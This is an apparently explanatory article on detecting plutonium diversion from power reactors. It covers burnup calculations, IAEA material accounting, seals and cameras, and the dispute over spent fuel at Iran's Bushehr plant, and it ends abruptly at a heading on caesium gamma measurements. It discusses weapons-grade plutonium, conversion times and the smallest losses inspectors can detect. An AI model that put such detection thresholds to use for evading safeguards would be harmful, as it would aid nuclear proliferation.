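# Detecting plutonium diversion from power reactors: burnup, fuel accounting and antineutrino monitoring

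## How a power reactor makes plutonium and what inspectors look for

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Most are based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Under the treaty, every member state other than the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to make nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme. Power reactors matter to safeguards because every reactor that runs on uranium also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb as well as in a power station. *Colloquium*, a review of neutrino detectors for nuclear security by Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues (2019), lists 454 operating civilian power reactors. It estimates that the spent fuel under safeguards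 contains thousands of times the amount of plutonium that the IAEA assumes for one weapon.

A power reactor makes plutonium whenever it runs, so the presence of plutonium is not a sign of wrongdoing. Inspectors check whether the operator runs the reactor as declared and whether the fuel's location matches the records. The first check depends heavily on how long the fuel stays in the core.

### From uranium to plutonium

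Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, which are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Slow neutrons readily split uranium-235 but not uranium-238. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary ("light") water as coolant and need fuel with roughly 3 to 5% uranium-235. The Canadian CANDU design uses heavy water, which absorbs fewer neutrons, so it can run on natural uranium. In both cases, about 95% or more of the fresh fuel is uranium-238.

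When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases heat and two or three neutrons. One of these neutrons has to split another nucleus to keep the chain reaction going, and uranium-238 absorbs some of the others. Each absorption turns a uranium-238 nucleus into uranium-239, which has a half-life of about 23 minutes and decays into neptunium-239 by emitting an electron. Neptunium-239 has a half-life of a little over two days and emits another electron to become plutonium-239. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so almost none of it decays during a power station's lifetime.

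The new plutonium stays in the core and absorbs neutrons. About two-thirds of the plutonium-239 nuclei that absorb a neutron split, releasing heat, and the rest become plutonium-240. Slow neutrons hardly ever split plutonium-240, so it stays in the fuel until it captures another neutron and becomes plutonium-241. Plutonium-241 splits easily, but some of it captures a neutron instead and becomes plutonium-242. By the time fuel leaves a light-water reactor, plutonium has supplied roughly a third of the fuel's energy.

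The order of these steps explains why short irradiation gives purer plutonium-239. At first, the amount of plutonium-239 grows in proportion to the time t, because the stock of uranium-238 hardly changes. Plutonium-240 can form only from existing plutonium-239, so its amount grows in proportion to t². If each plutonium-239 nucleus has a chance c per day of turning into plutonium-240, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 after t days is about ct/2, so halving the time halves the ratio. This holds only early on, because fission and further capture later consume both isotopes and the mixture changes more slowly.

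### Burnup

Days in the core are a poor yardstick, because a reactor may run at half power or stand idle. Engineers use burnup instead, the energy that each tonne of fuel has given up:

burnup (MWd/t) = thermal power (MW) × days at that power ÷ tonnes of uranium in the fresh fuel

The unit of burnup is the megawatt-day per tonne; a thousand of these make one gigawatt-day per tonne (GWd/t). Thermal power is all the heat the reactor produces, about three times the electricity the plant sends out.

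A pressurized-water reactor, the most common type of light-water reactor, might produce 3,000 MW of heat and about 1,000 MW of electricity. If it runs at full power for a year and uses up 24 tonnes of fuel, the burnup is 3,000 × 365 ÷ 24, or about 45,600 MWd/t. At that point roughly one heavy atom in twenty has split. The 24 tonnes are a year's supply, which is only part of the core. Operators of light-water reactors replace between a fifth and a third of the fuel at each refuelling, so a given assembly (a bundle of fuel rods that moves as one unit) stays in for several cycles.

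A typical CANDU produces about 2,060 MW of heat from a core of about 86 tonnes of uranium. Fuel that spends the equivalent of 310 full-power days in the core leaves with a burnup of 2,060 × 310 ÷ 86, or about 7,400 MWd/t. The fuel is natural uranium, which has too little uranium-235 to reach a much higher burnup. Because the burnup is low, the reactor needs a lot of fuel. At 7,500 MWd/t, it uses about 275 kg of uranium a day, or 14 or 15 of its small bundles. The pressurized-water reactor produces nearly 50% more heat but uses an average of 66 kg a day.

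| Fuel | Burnup (MWd/t) | Plutonium-239 as a share of all plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Short irradiation | about 1,000 or less | about 93% or more |
| CANDU, normal discharge | about 7,500 | about two thirds |
| Pressurized-water reactor, normal discharge | about 45,000 | about half |

These are rounded, typical values, and burnup alone doesn't determine the plutonium mixture, which also depends on the type of reactor. CANDU fuel has a sixth of the burnup of light-water fuel, yet about a quarter of the plutonium in each is plutonium-240. CANDU fuel is natural uranium, which contains fewer fissile atoms, so producing the same energy from a tonne of it takes more neutrons, and the plutonium absorbs more of them. Within one type of reactor, the plutonium mixture follows burnup much more closely, and low burnup does mean a high share of plutonium-239.

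Weapons-grade plutonium contains about 93% or more plutonium-239. Reactor-grade plutonium comes from fuel with normal power-reactor burnup and has a larger share of the heavier isotopes. The US Department of Energy classifies plutonium by its plutonium-240 content, with less than 7% being weapons-grade, more than 19% reactor-grade, and anything in between "fuel-grade". Plutonium-240 emits neutrons spontaneously, and some of the other isotopes add heat and radiation. These properties make a weapon harder to build, but specialists disagree about how unsuitable they make reactor-grade plutonium for weapons.

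### How much, and how soon

Safeguards accounting does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. The current IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This amount allows for processing losses and is not a critical mass. For plutonium it is 8 kg, whatever the mixture of isotopes, provided that less than 80% is plutonium-238, as Bernstein and colleagues also note. Plutonium in spent power-reactor fuel is always far below that limit, so a kilogram of reactor-grade plutonium counts the same as a kilogram of weapons-grade. Burnup matters to inspectors mainly as evidence of how the operator has run the reactor.

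Spent light-water fuel is about 1% plutonium. The reactor above discharges 24 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 240 kg of plutonium, or 30 significant quantities. A single assembly from a large pressurized-water reactor starts with about half a tonne of uranium and ends with around 5 kg of plutonium, so two assemblies contain more than one significant quantity (8 kg).

Not everyone accepts the figure. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* discusses an earlier proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. At a power reactor, one missing assembly would then exceed the threshold, instead of two, but inspectors there already have to explain a single missing assembly. The proposal would matter much more at plants that handle plutonium as powder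 or solution, where measurement limits determine how small a loss can be detected.

Inspections also have to be frequent enough to catch a loss within about the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates this time on the assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else. Its estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide and similar unirradiated compounds, one to three months for plutonium still inside irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched or natural uranium.

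The timeliness goals follow from these estimates and set how soon the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity. The usual figures come from the glossary's previous edition, in which the IAEA set one month for unirradiated material directly usable in a weapon, three months for the same material in irradiated form, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation. At an ordinary power reactor, this meant three months for the plutonium in spent fuel and a year for fresh low-enriched fuel. Even then, the IAEA could allow itself longer in a state where it had concluded that no undeclared material or activities existed.

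The 2022 edition drops this list but keeps the conversion times. The IAEA now also sets performance targets for each state, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. The older numbers are still a fair guide to the orders of magnitude, but they no longer apply uniformly.

### Diversion and misuse

A state could break its undertakings at a declared reactor by removing declared material, which is diversion, or by making material that it does not declare. Under a comprehensive agreement, the kind that the treaty requires of states without nuclear weapons, the IAEA defines diversion as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, inspectors need not find out where missing material went or what anyone did with it, as the IAEA (1985) explained in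 a booklet on how it inspects each type of plant. It is enough that a spent assembly is gone and the state cannot account for it.

Misuse, under the same kind of agreement, is the undeclared production, processing or use of nuclear material at a declared facility. In the glossary's example, an operator irradiates undeclared uranium in a reactor and then removes it. The state gains plutonium even though every declared assembly may still be in place, so a perfect count of the declared fuel does not rule out misuse. Inspectors also need to know what else went into the core and whether the reactor ran as the operator reported.

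The wording differs where a state has accepted safeguards only on particular items, such as one imported reactor. The agreement then forbids any military use of the listed material or equipment but does not cover the state's other plants. A secret reactor is a separate problem, because inspecting declared plants will not directly reveal it.

Short irradiation is not by itself diversion or misuse. Safeguards agreements set no minimum burnup, and operators can remove fuel early for legitimate reasons, such as a leaking rod. The first fuel discharged from a new reactor always has a lower burnup than later fuel. But running a power reactor to make weapons-grade plutonium makes little commercial sense, and it leaves traces that can be derived directly from the burnup formula.

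If the operator of the 3,000 MW reactor discharged all its fuel at 1,000 MWd/t instead of 45,600, the reactor would need about 45 times as much fuel to produce the same heat. If the 24 tonnes used each year are a third of the core, the whole core weighs 72 tonnes and would reach 1,000 MWd/t after 24 days at full power. The operator would then have to shut down, open the vessel and reload. The IAEA's 1985 booklet put a normal shutdown for refuelling and maintenance at about six weeks, so even with much faster work the reactor would be idle for a large part of the year. Fuel deliveries would rise sharply, electricity output would fall sharply, and the storage pond would fill with assemblies of very low burnup.

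Nobody expects a case this crude. An operator who removed only part of the core early would leave fainter signs: a discharge ahead of schedule, more fuel used per unit of electricity, and assemblies in the pond with measurably lower burnup than their neighbours. Early discharge is harder to detect at a CANDU reactor because its normal burnup is only seven or eight times the 1,000 MWd/t of the example, and it refuels while running, so the operator doesn't need to shut it down.

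To find such traces, inspectors compare accounting records, which list the nuclear material, with operating records, which include the heat the reactor produced over a period and the position of each fuel element at any time. From the power history, inspectors can calculate how much uranium the reactor should have consumed and how much plutonium it should have made, and the accounts must match those amounts. The comparison is only as reliable as the power record, which comes from the operator. The IAEA's glossary lists independent checks on that record, including a neutron monitor outside the reactor's shielding and a system that calculates the heat from the coolant's temperature and flow. The second is used mainly at research reactors.

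Inspectors do all this without any specific suspicion. The IAEA wrote in 1985 that it tests hypotheses of diversion, and compared this to airport security, which must allow that any bag might hold something forbidden without suspecting any particular passenger. Most irregularities turn out to be clerical or measurement errors, but each one still needs an explanation.

### Counting items and measuring bulk material

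The basic tool for detecting diversion is a balance, much like a stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator divides the plant into areas and keeps a running book inventory for each. From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory, and inspectors verify it. The difference between the two is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

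At a reactor, the stock consists of fuel assemblies or bundles. The IAEA classes most reactors as item facilities, meaning that all their nuclear material is in identifiable units that stay intact. Item accounting tracks these units by counting and identifying them. Inspectors also measure radiation from a random sample to confirm that the items match the records. Unlike weighing, counting has no margin of error, so the material unaccounted for should be exactly zero. Any other result indicates a problem, often a bookkeeping mistake, and requires investigation.

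The plutonium figure for each assembly is less certain than the count of assemblies, because at the reactor it is calculated from the assembly's fresh composition and its history in the core. The IAEA pointed out in 1985 that the actual content becomes known only when a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel. Much spent fuel is never reprocessed. The uncertainty does not affect the accounts as long as the assembly stays whole, because whatever plutonium it holds is still inside it.

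Once a reprocessing plant chops up fuel assemblies and dissolves them in acid, inspectors can no longer count them. The plant separates the plutonium, which then moves through tanks and pipes as a solution and leaves as powder. Operators and inspectors have to weigh, sample and analyse the material, and each measurement has an error. Some material also clings to equipment, where they can only estimate the amount. As a result, the plant's accounts never balance exactly, and a discrepancy is normal.

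Measurement uncertainty matters more at larger plants. The IAEA gives 1% (one standard deviation) as the expected uncertainty of a plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant. Japan's Rokkasho plant has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If that fuel is 1% plutonium, it contains 8 tonnes of plutonium, so the uncertainty on a single annual balance would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

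Inspectors must ignore differences smaller than about 1.65 standard deviations to keep false alarms down to 5%. A real loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.28 standard deviations to be caught nine times out of ten. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore 2.93 standard deviations, about 234 kg or 29 significant quantities. By the same arithmetic, an annual balance could reliably reveal a loss of 8 kg only at a plant that handles no more than about 270 kg of plutonium a year, little more than the yearly output of the single reactor described above.

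In practice, inspectors at large plants draw up balances more than once a year, so each covers less material, and they watch the process between measurements. This takes far more work than inspecting a reactor, and it still cannot give the plain yes or no that a count gives.

### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

A fuel count only shows what was there on the day inspectors made it. Inspectors are at a reactor for only a few days a year, so they use containment and surveillance to get some assurance about the rest of the time. Containment means physical barriers, such as a reactor vessel, a wall or a storage cask, that nobody can open or pass without leaving a sign. Surveillance means observation by cameras, radiation monitors or the inspectors themselves.

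Inspectors use seals to tell whether someone has opened a container, but seals do not prevent opening. Some are simple, uniquely identifiable loops of wire or optical fibre, which inspectors check on the spot or at headquarters. Others contain battery-powered electronics that monitor the loop continuously and log each opening and closing. At a light-water reactor, a seal can show whether the closed vessel has been opened, while cameras cover the spent fuel pond. Spent fuel can leave the pond only in a large, heavy container. A radiation monitor at a doorway detects irradiated fuel that passes through.

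This equipment is meant to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements instead of repeating them. If they identified 100 assemblies in March and find the seals and camera records in order in June, they can assume the same 100 assemblies are still there. Bernstein and colleagues stress that this method confirms the presence of spent fuel only while the record is unbroken.

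Containment and surveillance can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a light going out, a camera breaking down, or a worker cutting a seal in an emergency. The IAEA does not treat such a failure as proof that anything is missing. Inspectors respond by verifying the material again, and the difficulty depends on where it is. Fresh fuel in a rack is easy to examine. Spent fuel is intensely radioactive and lies under metres of water, and fuel in the core of a light-water reactor is out of reach until the vessel next opens, which may be a year and a half away. Where verifying the material again would be difficult, the IAEA therefore normally uses dual containment and surveillance measures to increase confidence in the results and reduce the need to re-examine the fuel.

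## Bushehr: inspecting a reactor that must shut down to refuel

Bushehr, on Iran's Gulf coast, is the country's only working nuclear power plant. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, built the reactor and has helped to run it since 2011. The reactor is a VVER-1000, a Russian pressurized-water design, and produces about 3,000 MW of heat, the same as the reactor in the burnup example. According to Rosatom's chief executive, the core contains around 70 tonnes of fuel and the site holds about 210 tonnes of spent fuel (The Moscow Times, 2026). A core of this type has 163 assemblies, so the spent fuel amounts to roughly 490 assemblies.

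Iran has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and in normal times the IAEA inspects Bushehr much as it inspects light-water reactors in Japan or Sweden.

### The inspection routine

The core of a light-water reactor sits in a steel vessel at high pressure, under a bolted lid and a heavy shield, so the operator can reach the fuel only after a shutdown. Inspectors therefore put a seal on the shield. As long as the seal is intact, the fuel loaded at the last refuelling is still there. Where necessary, the IAEA adds a camera in the reactor hall as a back-up.

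Other cameras cover the pond. Moving a spent-fuel cask is slow, so still pictures taken at intervals are enough to record it. Inspectors count how often a cask appears or disappears in the pictures and compare the number with the operator's records. If the operator ships spent fuel, inspectors watch the loading or seal the cask.

Inspectors make their longest inspection during refuelling, after the operator has replaced the old fuel and rearranged the rest but before the vessel is closed. They check all the fuel in the fresh-fuel store, the open core and the spent-fuel pond, counting the assemblies and reading the serial numbers engraved on them. In some designs, workers can take an assembly apart and exchange single rods, so a matching serial number is weaker evidence that the assembly is intact, and the IAEA asks for more detailed accounts. For spent fuel, inspectors also look for Cherenkov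 light, a blue glow that intense radiation produces in water and that a dummy assembly would lack. The operator then closes the vessel, and inspectors seal it for another twelve to eighteen months.

These inspections take few people. In the IAEA's typical plan, published in 1985, the inspections around refuelling took 7 to 11 person-days, and three shorter visits during the rest of the year took another 4 to 6 in total. For most plants, the year's work came to about 14 to 16 person-days, against a maximum of 50.

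On the shorter visits, inspectors service the cameras, collect the pictures, examine the seals and check the accounting records. Counting the refuelling inspection, they visit the plant about every three months, in line with the timeliness goal for spent fuel. This interval limits how quickly the cameras can warn of a diversion. If a cask left the pond the day after a visit, inspectors would not see the pictures for nearly three months.

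At a site with several reactors, the IAEA inspects all the units at once, or watches the others closely while it inspects one, so that nobody can have the same assembly counted twice. Bushehr will need this too if Iran completes the second reactor it is building there.

### Why an early shutdown would stand out

To remove lightly irradiated fuel, the operator would have to break the seal and open the vessel long before the next refuelling was due. Many people outside the plant would notice the shutdown. The Iranian grid would lose 1,000 MW of supply, about a billion kilowatt-hours over a normal six-week outage. Satellites can detect when a plant stops discharging warm water into the sea. Replacement fuel would have to come from Russia, and Rosatom would want to know why it was needed years early. The IAEA lists an unreported shutdown among the anomalies that could point to undeclared plutonium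 production.

Reactors also shut down for ordinary reasons, such as a faulty pump, and new reactors do so often. A shutdown is therefore a reason to investigate, but inspectors have to check the fuel to find out whether any was diverted. They can determine whether the operator opened the vessel, count any fuel assemblies removed, and measure their burnup.

### The young core of 2012

In November 2012, the IAEA reported that Iran had removed fuel from the Bushehr reactor on 22 October, little more than a year after it started up. In the German newspaper Die Welt, Hans Rühle, a former senior defence official, and the journalist Clemens Wergin took this as a clue to a crash programme for a plutonium bomb. PJ Media (2012) repeated their warning to American readers.

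Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official who heads the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, writes in *Blocking Iran's Other Option* (2026) that Iran withdrew all the fuel, which contained "near-weapons-grade" plutonium for roughly 20 bombs. He says the Pentagon sent surveillance drones over the plant to make sure that none of the fuel left for reprocessing elsewhere. Iran then put the fuel back. Russian industry sources at the time attributed the withdrawal to stray bolts found beneath the fuel, a fairly ordinary fault in a new plant.

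Sokolski's estimate of 20 bombs looks high. In another article he assumes 10 kg of plutonium per weapon and says that Bushehr's first load of fuel produced 0.4 grams per megawatt-day. On those figures, 20 bombs would have needed 200 kg, which would have taken 500,000 megawatt-days, or about 167 days at full power, from a reactor still in start-up tests. The average burnup would have been about 7,000 MWd/t, several times that of the "short irradiation" that gives weapons-grade plutonium. If the reactor had run less than that, the fuel would have contained less plutonium, but of a higher grade. Even a quarter of Sokolski's amount would have been about six significant quantities, so the concern was reasonable.

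Because of the safeguards, Iran could not unload the core unnoticed, and the IAEA told its member states within weeks. But inspectors could not infer Iran's intentions from the seal or the shutdown. While a large amount of lightly irradiated fuel was outside the vessel, assurance that none was being diverted depended on the cameras, the inspectors and, for Washington, its drones. Once the fuel was back in the core, further irradiation again lowered the share of plutonium-239 in its plutonium.

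The same limit applies to all the fuel that Bushehr has discharged since. An operator can take an old assembly from the pond without stopping the reactor, so monitoring the electricity supply would not reveal the removal. The argument over Bushehr in 2026 is mostly about the fuel in the pond.

### Access after two wars

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known working enrichment plants, and Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Bushehr was not damaged and became the only place in Iran where inspections continued, though not regularly. Sokolski wrote in *Missing from US-Iran talks* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, April 2026) that the last visit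 had been eight months earlier, on 27 August 2025. A plant on the normal schedule would have had two or three visits in that time.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. By early April, two projectiles had landed within the Bushehr site, as Sokolski notes, though the reactor was already in cold shutdown. The shutdown made the plant safer in a bombardment, but it also removed a warning that safeguards normally rely on. Opening the vessel of a reactor that is already off doesn't reduce its electricity output, so an outsider watching the grid would see no change. Seals and cameras could still record what happened, but no inspectors were coming to check them.

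On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board of Governors voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) reports that 23 governors voted in favour and Russia, China and Niger voted against. The agency inspected Bushehr on 12–15 September, the latest inspection for which it has given a date. The inspection appears in its confidential November report to member states, which Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes.

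Iran says inspectors have returned more recently. On 9 November, a foreign ministry spokesman announced that IAEA inspectors had visited Bushehr a few days before (NEWSru.co.il, *Инспекторы МАГАТЭ посетили АЭС в Бушере*, 2026). On 15 November, the spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said that inspections there take place periodically under both the contract with Russia and Iran's safeguards obligations, but acknowledged that most other cooperation with the agency was suspended (Telyashev, *В МИД Ирана заявили, что инспекции МАГАТЭ на АЭС "Бушер" проводятся регулярно*, 2026).

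The IAEA's public remarks are compatible with a November visit but do not confirm one. RIA Novosti's *МАГАТЭ надеется на возобновление инспекций в Иране в ближайшее время* (2026) reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said on 18 November that inspections had taken place only at Bushehr. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that he told the Board the quarter's only inspections were there. Neither article dates the inspections. The safest reading is that inspectors were certainly there in mid-September and may have returned in early November. Iran's word "periodically" fits the autumn of 2026 much better than the eight months Sokolski describes.

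Iran rejects blame for the lost access elsewhere. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran refused, in its correspondence with the agency, to discuss wider monitoring while the US president was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. The IAEA replied that it could resume at short notice and encouraged Iran to consider gradual steps.

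An interruption in inspections matters less at Bushehr than at the bombed enrichment sites. The IAEA's last figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kg, and its guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. Nobody outside Iran has verified any of it since June 2025, and part of it may be under rubble. Inspectors who lose continuity of knowledge of spent fuel in a pond can count the assemblies again, a task for which the IAEA allowed two or three person-days in 1985. A recount can show that all the fuel is still there, but if some is missing, inspectors may find out months too late.

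### Plutonium for more than 200 weapons

Sokolski argues that American negotiators have concentrated on uranium and overlooked a larger stock of plutonium. His calculation begins with the heat that Bushehr has produced since it started, which he takes from an IAEA database, and multiplies it by an average rate of plutonium production:

7,851,750 MWd × 0.25 g/MWd ≈ 1,960 kg

The first load of fuel had a lower enrichment and left the reactor sooner, so it produced more plutonium per megawatt-day. Allowing for this, Sokolski estimates about 2,100 kg of plutonium. That is enough for 210 weapons at 10 kg each, or about 260 significant quantities at the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kg.

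The amount is plausible. If spent light-water fuel is about 1% plutonium, 210 tonnes of it also contain 2,100 kg, or a little over 4 kg per assembly. However, the heat total includes energy from fuel still in the core, so some of the plutonium in Sokolski's calculation is not yet in the pond, which might change the answer by ten or twenty per cent. The serious disagreements are about how quickly Iran could use the plutonium and whether it would want to.

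Plutonium in spent fuel must be chemically separated from the uranium and fission products before it can be used in a weapon, and Sokolski thinks Iran could do this quickly. He cites a 1977 US General Accounting Office review of a proposal for a small, simple reprocessing plant. He says such a plant would take no more than six months to build and would yield enough plutonium for one bomb after ten days of operation. Once everything is in place, he estimates that making a bomb core would take two to three weeks, about the same as with Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel.

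He makes four demands. The IAEA should have cameras at Bushehr that transmit pictures every few minutes. Russia should take the spent fuel back once it has cooled for three years, with a Gulf state paying for this. Iran should stop building the second reactor during any moratorium on enrichment. Iran should also give up reprocessing and the production of plutonium and uranium oxides or metals, with no-notice inspections to verify that it has.

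The demand about spent fuel revives a 2005 agreement in which Russia promised to take back the fuel, which is still in Iran. In an interview with Leila Bazzi in *Beyond Natanz*, Sokolski suggested that cost was one reason, since irradiated assemblies are heavy and difficult to handle.

Stephen Rademaker, a former US assistant secretary of state, and R. Scott Kemp, a professor of nuclear science, share his concern. They wrote in August 2026 that the neglect of Bushehr's plutonium is "a major oversight", and they also speak of hundreds of bombs.

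### The case that the danger is overstated

Sasan Karimi of the University of Tehran answered Sokolski in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He argued that the proliferation risk from Bushehr has been exaggerated, according to Exchange Monitor's *Iran nuclear plant debate revives calls for tighter spent fuel safeguards*. In a further article that July, Sokolski replied that his critics had not addressed the research he cited, and asked why Iran would oppose such modest measures. He also points out in *Closing The Bulletin debate on Iran’s plutonium problem* that the Iranian government runs Karimi's university. That may be a reason to read Karimi with care, but it does not answer his argument.

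Some of Tehran's critics also doubt the risk. Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, told Fox News that the danger is limited because the plutonium is of undesirable quality and Iran would still need a reprocessing plant. She noted that inspections at Bushehr had resumed in August 2025.

The need for reprocessing is probably the sceptics' strongest argument. Sokolski's estimate of two to three weeks holds only if Iran already has a plant that can handle intensely radioactive fuel by remote control, and Iran has declared no such plant. He writes that Iran mastered the chemistry 30 years ago, but those experiments yielded a fraction of a gram of plutonium, tens of thousands of times less than a significant quantity. He concedes that nobody knows whether Iran has the facilities, but replies that the same uncertainty applies to its means of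 turning enriched uranium into metal. That is fair, but uranium enriched to 60% doesn't need reprocessing, so a state in a hurry would have reason to start with it.

Comparing 200 plutonium bombs with about 10 uranium bombs can also mislead, because most of the plutonium stock would make no difference to a state trying to build its first weapon. To use all of it, Iran would have to move some 490 assemblies in shielded casks to a plant that nobody has found. Two or three assemblies contain enough plutonium for one weapon, and that is the relevant amount for early warning. By that measure, Bushehr's pond is no different from the pond at any other large light-water reactor, and what matters is how well inspectors watch it.

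The sceptics can point to the fuel count at Bushehr. The fuel consists of large, identifiable objects under IAEA accounting, and inspectors were back in September 2026. Associated Press and Reuters both saw the IAEA's November report, and neither reported any missing spent fuel. The concerns stated in the report are the bombed sites, the enriched uranium, and an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the agency has never visited. The news coverage doesn't prove that all the fuel is accounted for, but missing assemblies at the only site open to inspection would have been major news.

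Stricker nevertheless suggests monthly inspections and removing the spent fuel, so she and Sokolski propose similar measures and disagree mainly about urgency. Monthly visits would cut the longest delay in detection from about 90 days to about 30, without new equipment.

In *Addressing Iran's Plutonium Pathway*, Bailey Schiff (2026) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, attributes the figure of 200 weapons to others but shares the concern behind it. With the Arak heavy-water reactor destroyed, the spent fuel at Bushehr is the remaining plutonium source. She argues that the United States must make sure Iran never reprocesses it, and notes that the June 2026 US-Iran memorandum agreed in Islamabad did not mention reprocessing. The 2015 nuclear deal went only a little further. It set no limits on Iran's light-water reactors, and after 15 years it left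 spent fuel disposal and the reprocessing ban to Iran's voluntary commitments, as The Cipher Brief explained.

If reprocessing were banned, any reprocessing plant that inspectors or intelligence agencies found would be a violation, whatever Iran said it was for. The ban would do less against a plant that nobody found, and the first sign of diversion would then have to come from the spent fuel pond.

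### Reactor-grade plutonium in weapons

Stricker's remark about quality is part of an argument much older than the Bushehr dispute. In 1962 the United States exploded a device containing what it called reactor-grade plutonium at its Nevada test site. The government disclosed the test in 1977 and released a few more details in 1994, including that the plutonium came from Britain and the yield was below 20 kilotons. It has not published the plutonium's mix of isotopes.

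Sceptics base their reply on that omission. In 1962 American officials called all plutonium that was not weapons-grade "reactor-grade". The intermediate class, fuel-grade, came later. British reactors of that period ran at low burnup, so their plutonium may have been what specialists now call fuel-grade. If so, the test provides little evidence about plutonium from fuel with a burnup of 45,000 MWd/t, where only about half the plutonium is plutonium-239.

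US officials have never relied on that test alone. In 1997 the Department of Energy stated that a country with only first-generation weapons technology could make a bomb from reactor-grade plutonium with an assured yield of one or a few kilotons and a probable yield well above that. It added that an advanced nuclear state could make such bombs perform as well as those using weapons-grade plutonium. Sokolski also cites two American weapons designers, Robert Selden and Bruce Goodwin, who as recently as 2025 rejected the idea that reactor-grade plutonium cannot make workable bombs. He writes that Iran could achieve yields like those of Hiroshima or Nagasaki. This goes further than the department's statement, which described such yields as possible but did not call them assured.

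Skeptics can accept all this and still ask why any state would choose plutonium from a power reactor. It is hotter and more radioactive than weapons-grade plutonium, and no country is known to have built its arsenal from the spent fuel of ordinary power reactors. RealClearWorld's *The Dilemma of Bushehr* (2010) described power reactors as less attractive for weapons than enrichment plants or reactors built to make plutonium, but insisted that a state could use them.

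Sokolski admits that nobody has used a power reactor in this way, and told Bazzi that such a reactor is like a loaded gun that has not been fired. He cited three cases that came close. The United States makes tritium for its weapons in power reactors, the Reagan administration had a plan to make weapons plutonium in unfinished light-water reactors in Washington state, and a Turkish study in 1970 concluded that light-water reactors could serve this purpose. These examples show that governments have considered power reactors as a military resource. They are weaker evidence about old spent fuel, because a government trying to make weapons plutonium in such a reactor would probably irradiate the fuel only briefly, which would require the visible shutdowns described above.

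People with access to the classified evidence have said for decades that reactor-grade plutonium can produce a nuclear explosion, and doubts about the plutonium mixture used in the 1962 test do not refute them. But the sceptics have the better argument when they say Iran would not choose this plutonium over uranium already enriched to 60%, at least while Iran can still get at that uranium. If Iran gave up the uranium in a deal or could not recover it from rubble, the plutonium in Bushehr's fuel would become more attractive by comparison.

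### Near-real-time surveillance

Sokolski wants near-real-time cameras at Bushehr. By his account, the existing cameras store their pictures until an inspector collects them, normally after 90 days. A near-real-time system takes a picture every five or ten minutes and sends it to inspectors over optical fibre or a secure satellite link. Iran accepted such monitoring at its Natanz enrichment plant. Sokolski says that after the 2015 deal the IAEA asked for the same at Bushehr, Iran refused, and the Obama administration did not press the point.

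Transmitting the pictures would give inspectors much more warning. If fuel were removed on a random day, inspectors relying on stored pictures would learn of it about 45 days later on average, and 90 days later at worst. If Iran needed three months to turn spent fuel into weapon parts, the top of the IAEA's range, an average delay would still leave six weeks to respond. If it needed only one month, or Sokolski's two to three weeks, inspectors would usually see the pictures after the work was finished. Transmission would cut the delay to minutes. Staff in Vienna would also notice if the pictures stopped and have reason to send inspectors, whereas a camera that fails today may go unnoticed until the next visit.

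Inspectors would still need Iran to let them into the plant, because a camera can show that a cask has moved but not what is inside it. Iran disabled monitoring cameras elsewhere in the years after the United States left the 2015 deal, as CNN recounts, and the agency could not make it turn them back on. War would add false alarms, because bombing a power line can also black out a camera. Given its complaints about confidentiality, Iran would also find it hard to accept live pictures from inside a plant that a foreign president has threatened to attack.

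Sokolski answers the charge of singling out Iran by proposing to require near-real-time surveillance at every large reactor under IAEA safeguards.

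## Measuring the burnup of fuel after it leaves the core

Seals and cameras show whether fuel has moved, but not how long it spent in the core. To check that, inspectors have to measure the fuel, and they can't just look for radiation from its plutonium because other radiation masks it. *Irradiated Fuel Measurements*, Phillips's chapter in the 1991 Los Alamos manual on nuclear measurement, describes fuel with a burnup of 46.8 GWd/t that contains more plutonium-239 than caesium-137, a common fission product. Yet the caesium emits about 27 million times as many gamma rays at its main energy as the plutonium does.

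Inspectors measure radiation from substances whose amounts depend on burnup and compare the result with the operator's records. The readings also depend on the fuel's cooling time, which is the time since it left the core, and its initial enrichment, which is the share of uranium-235 in the fresh fuel.

### Gamma rays from caesium

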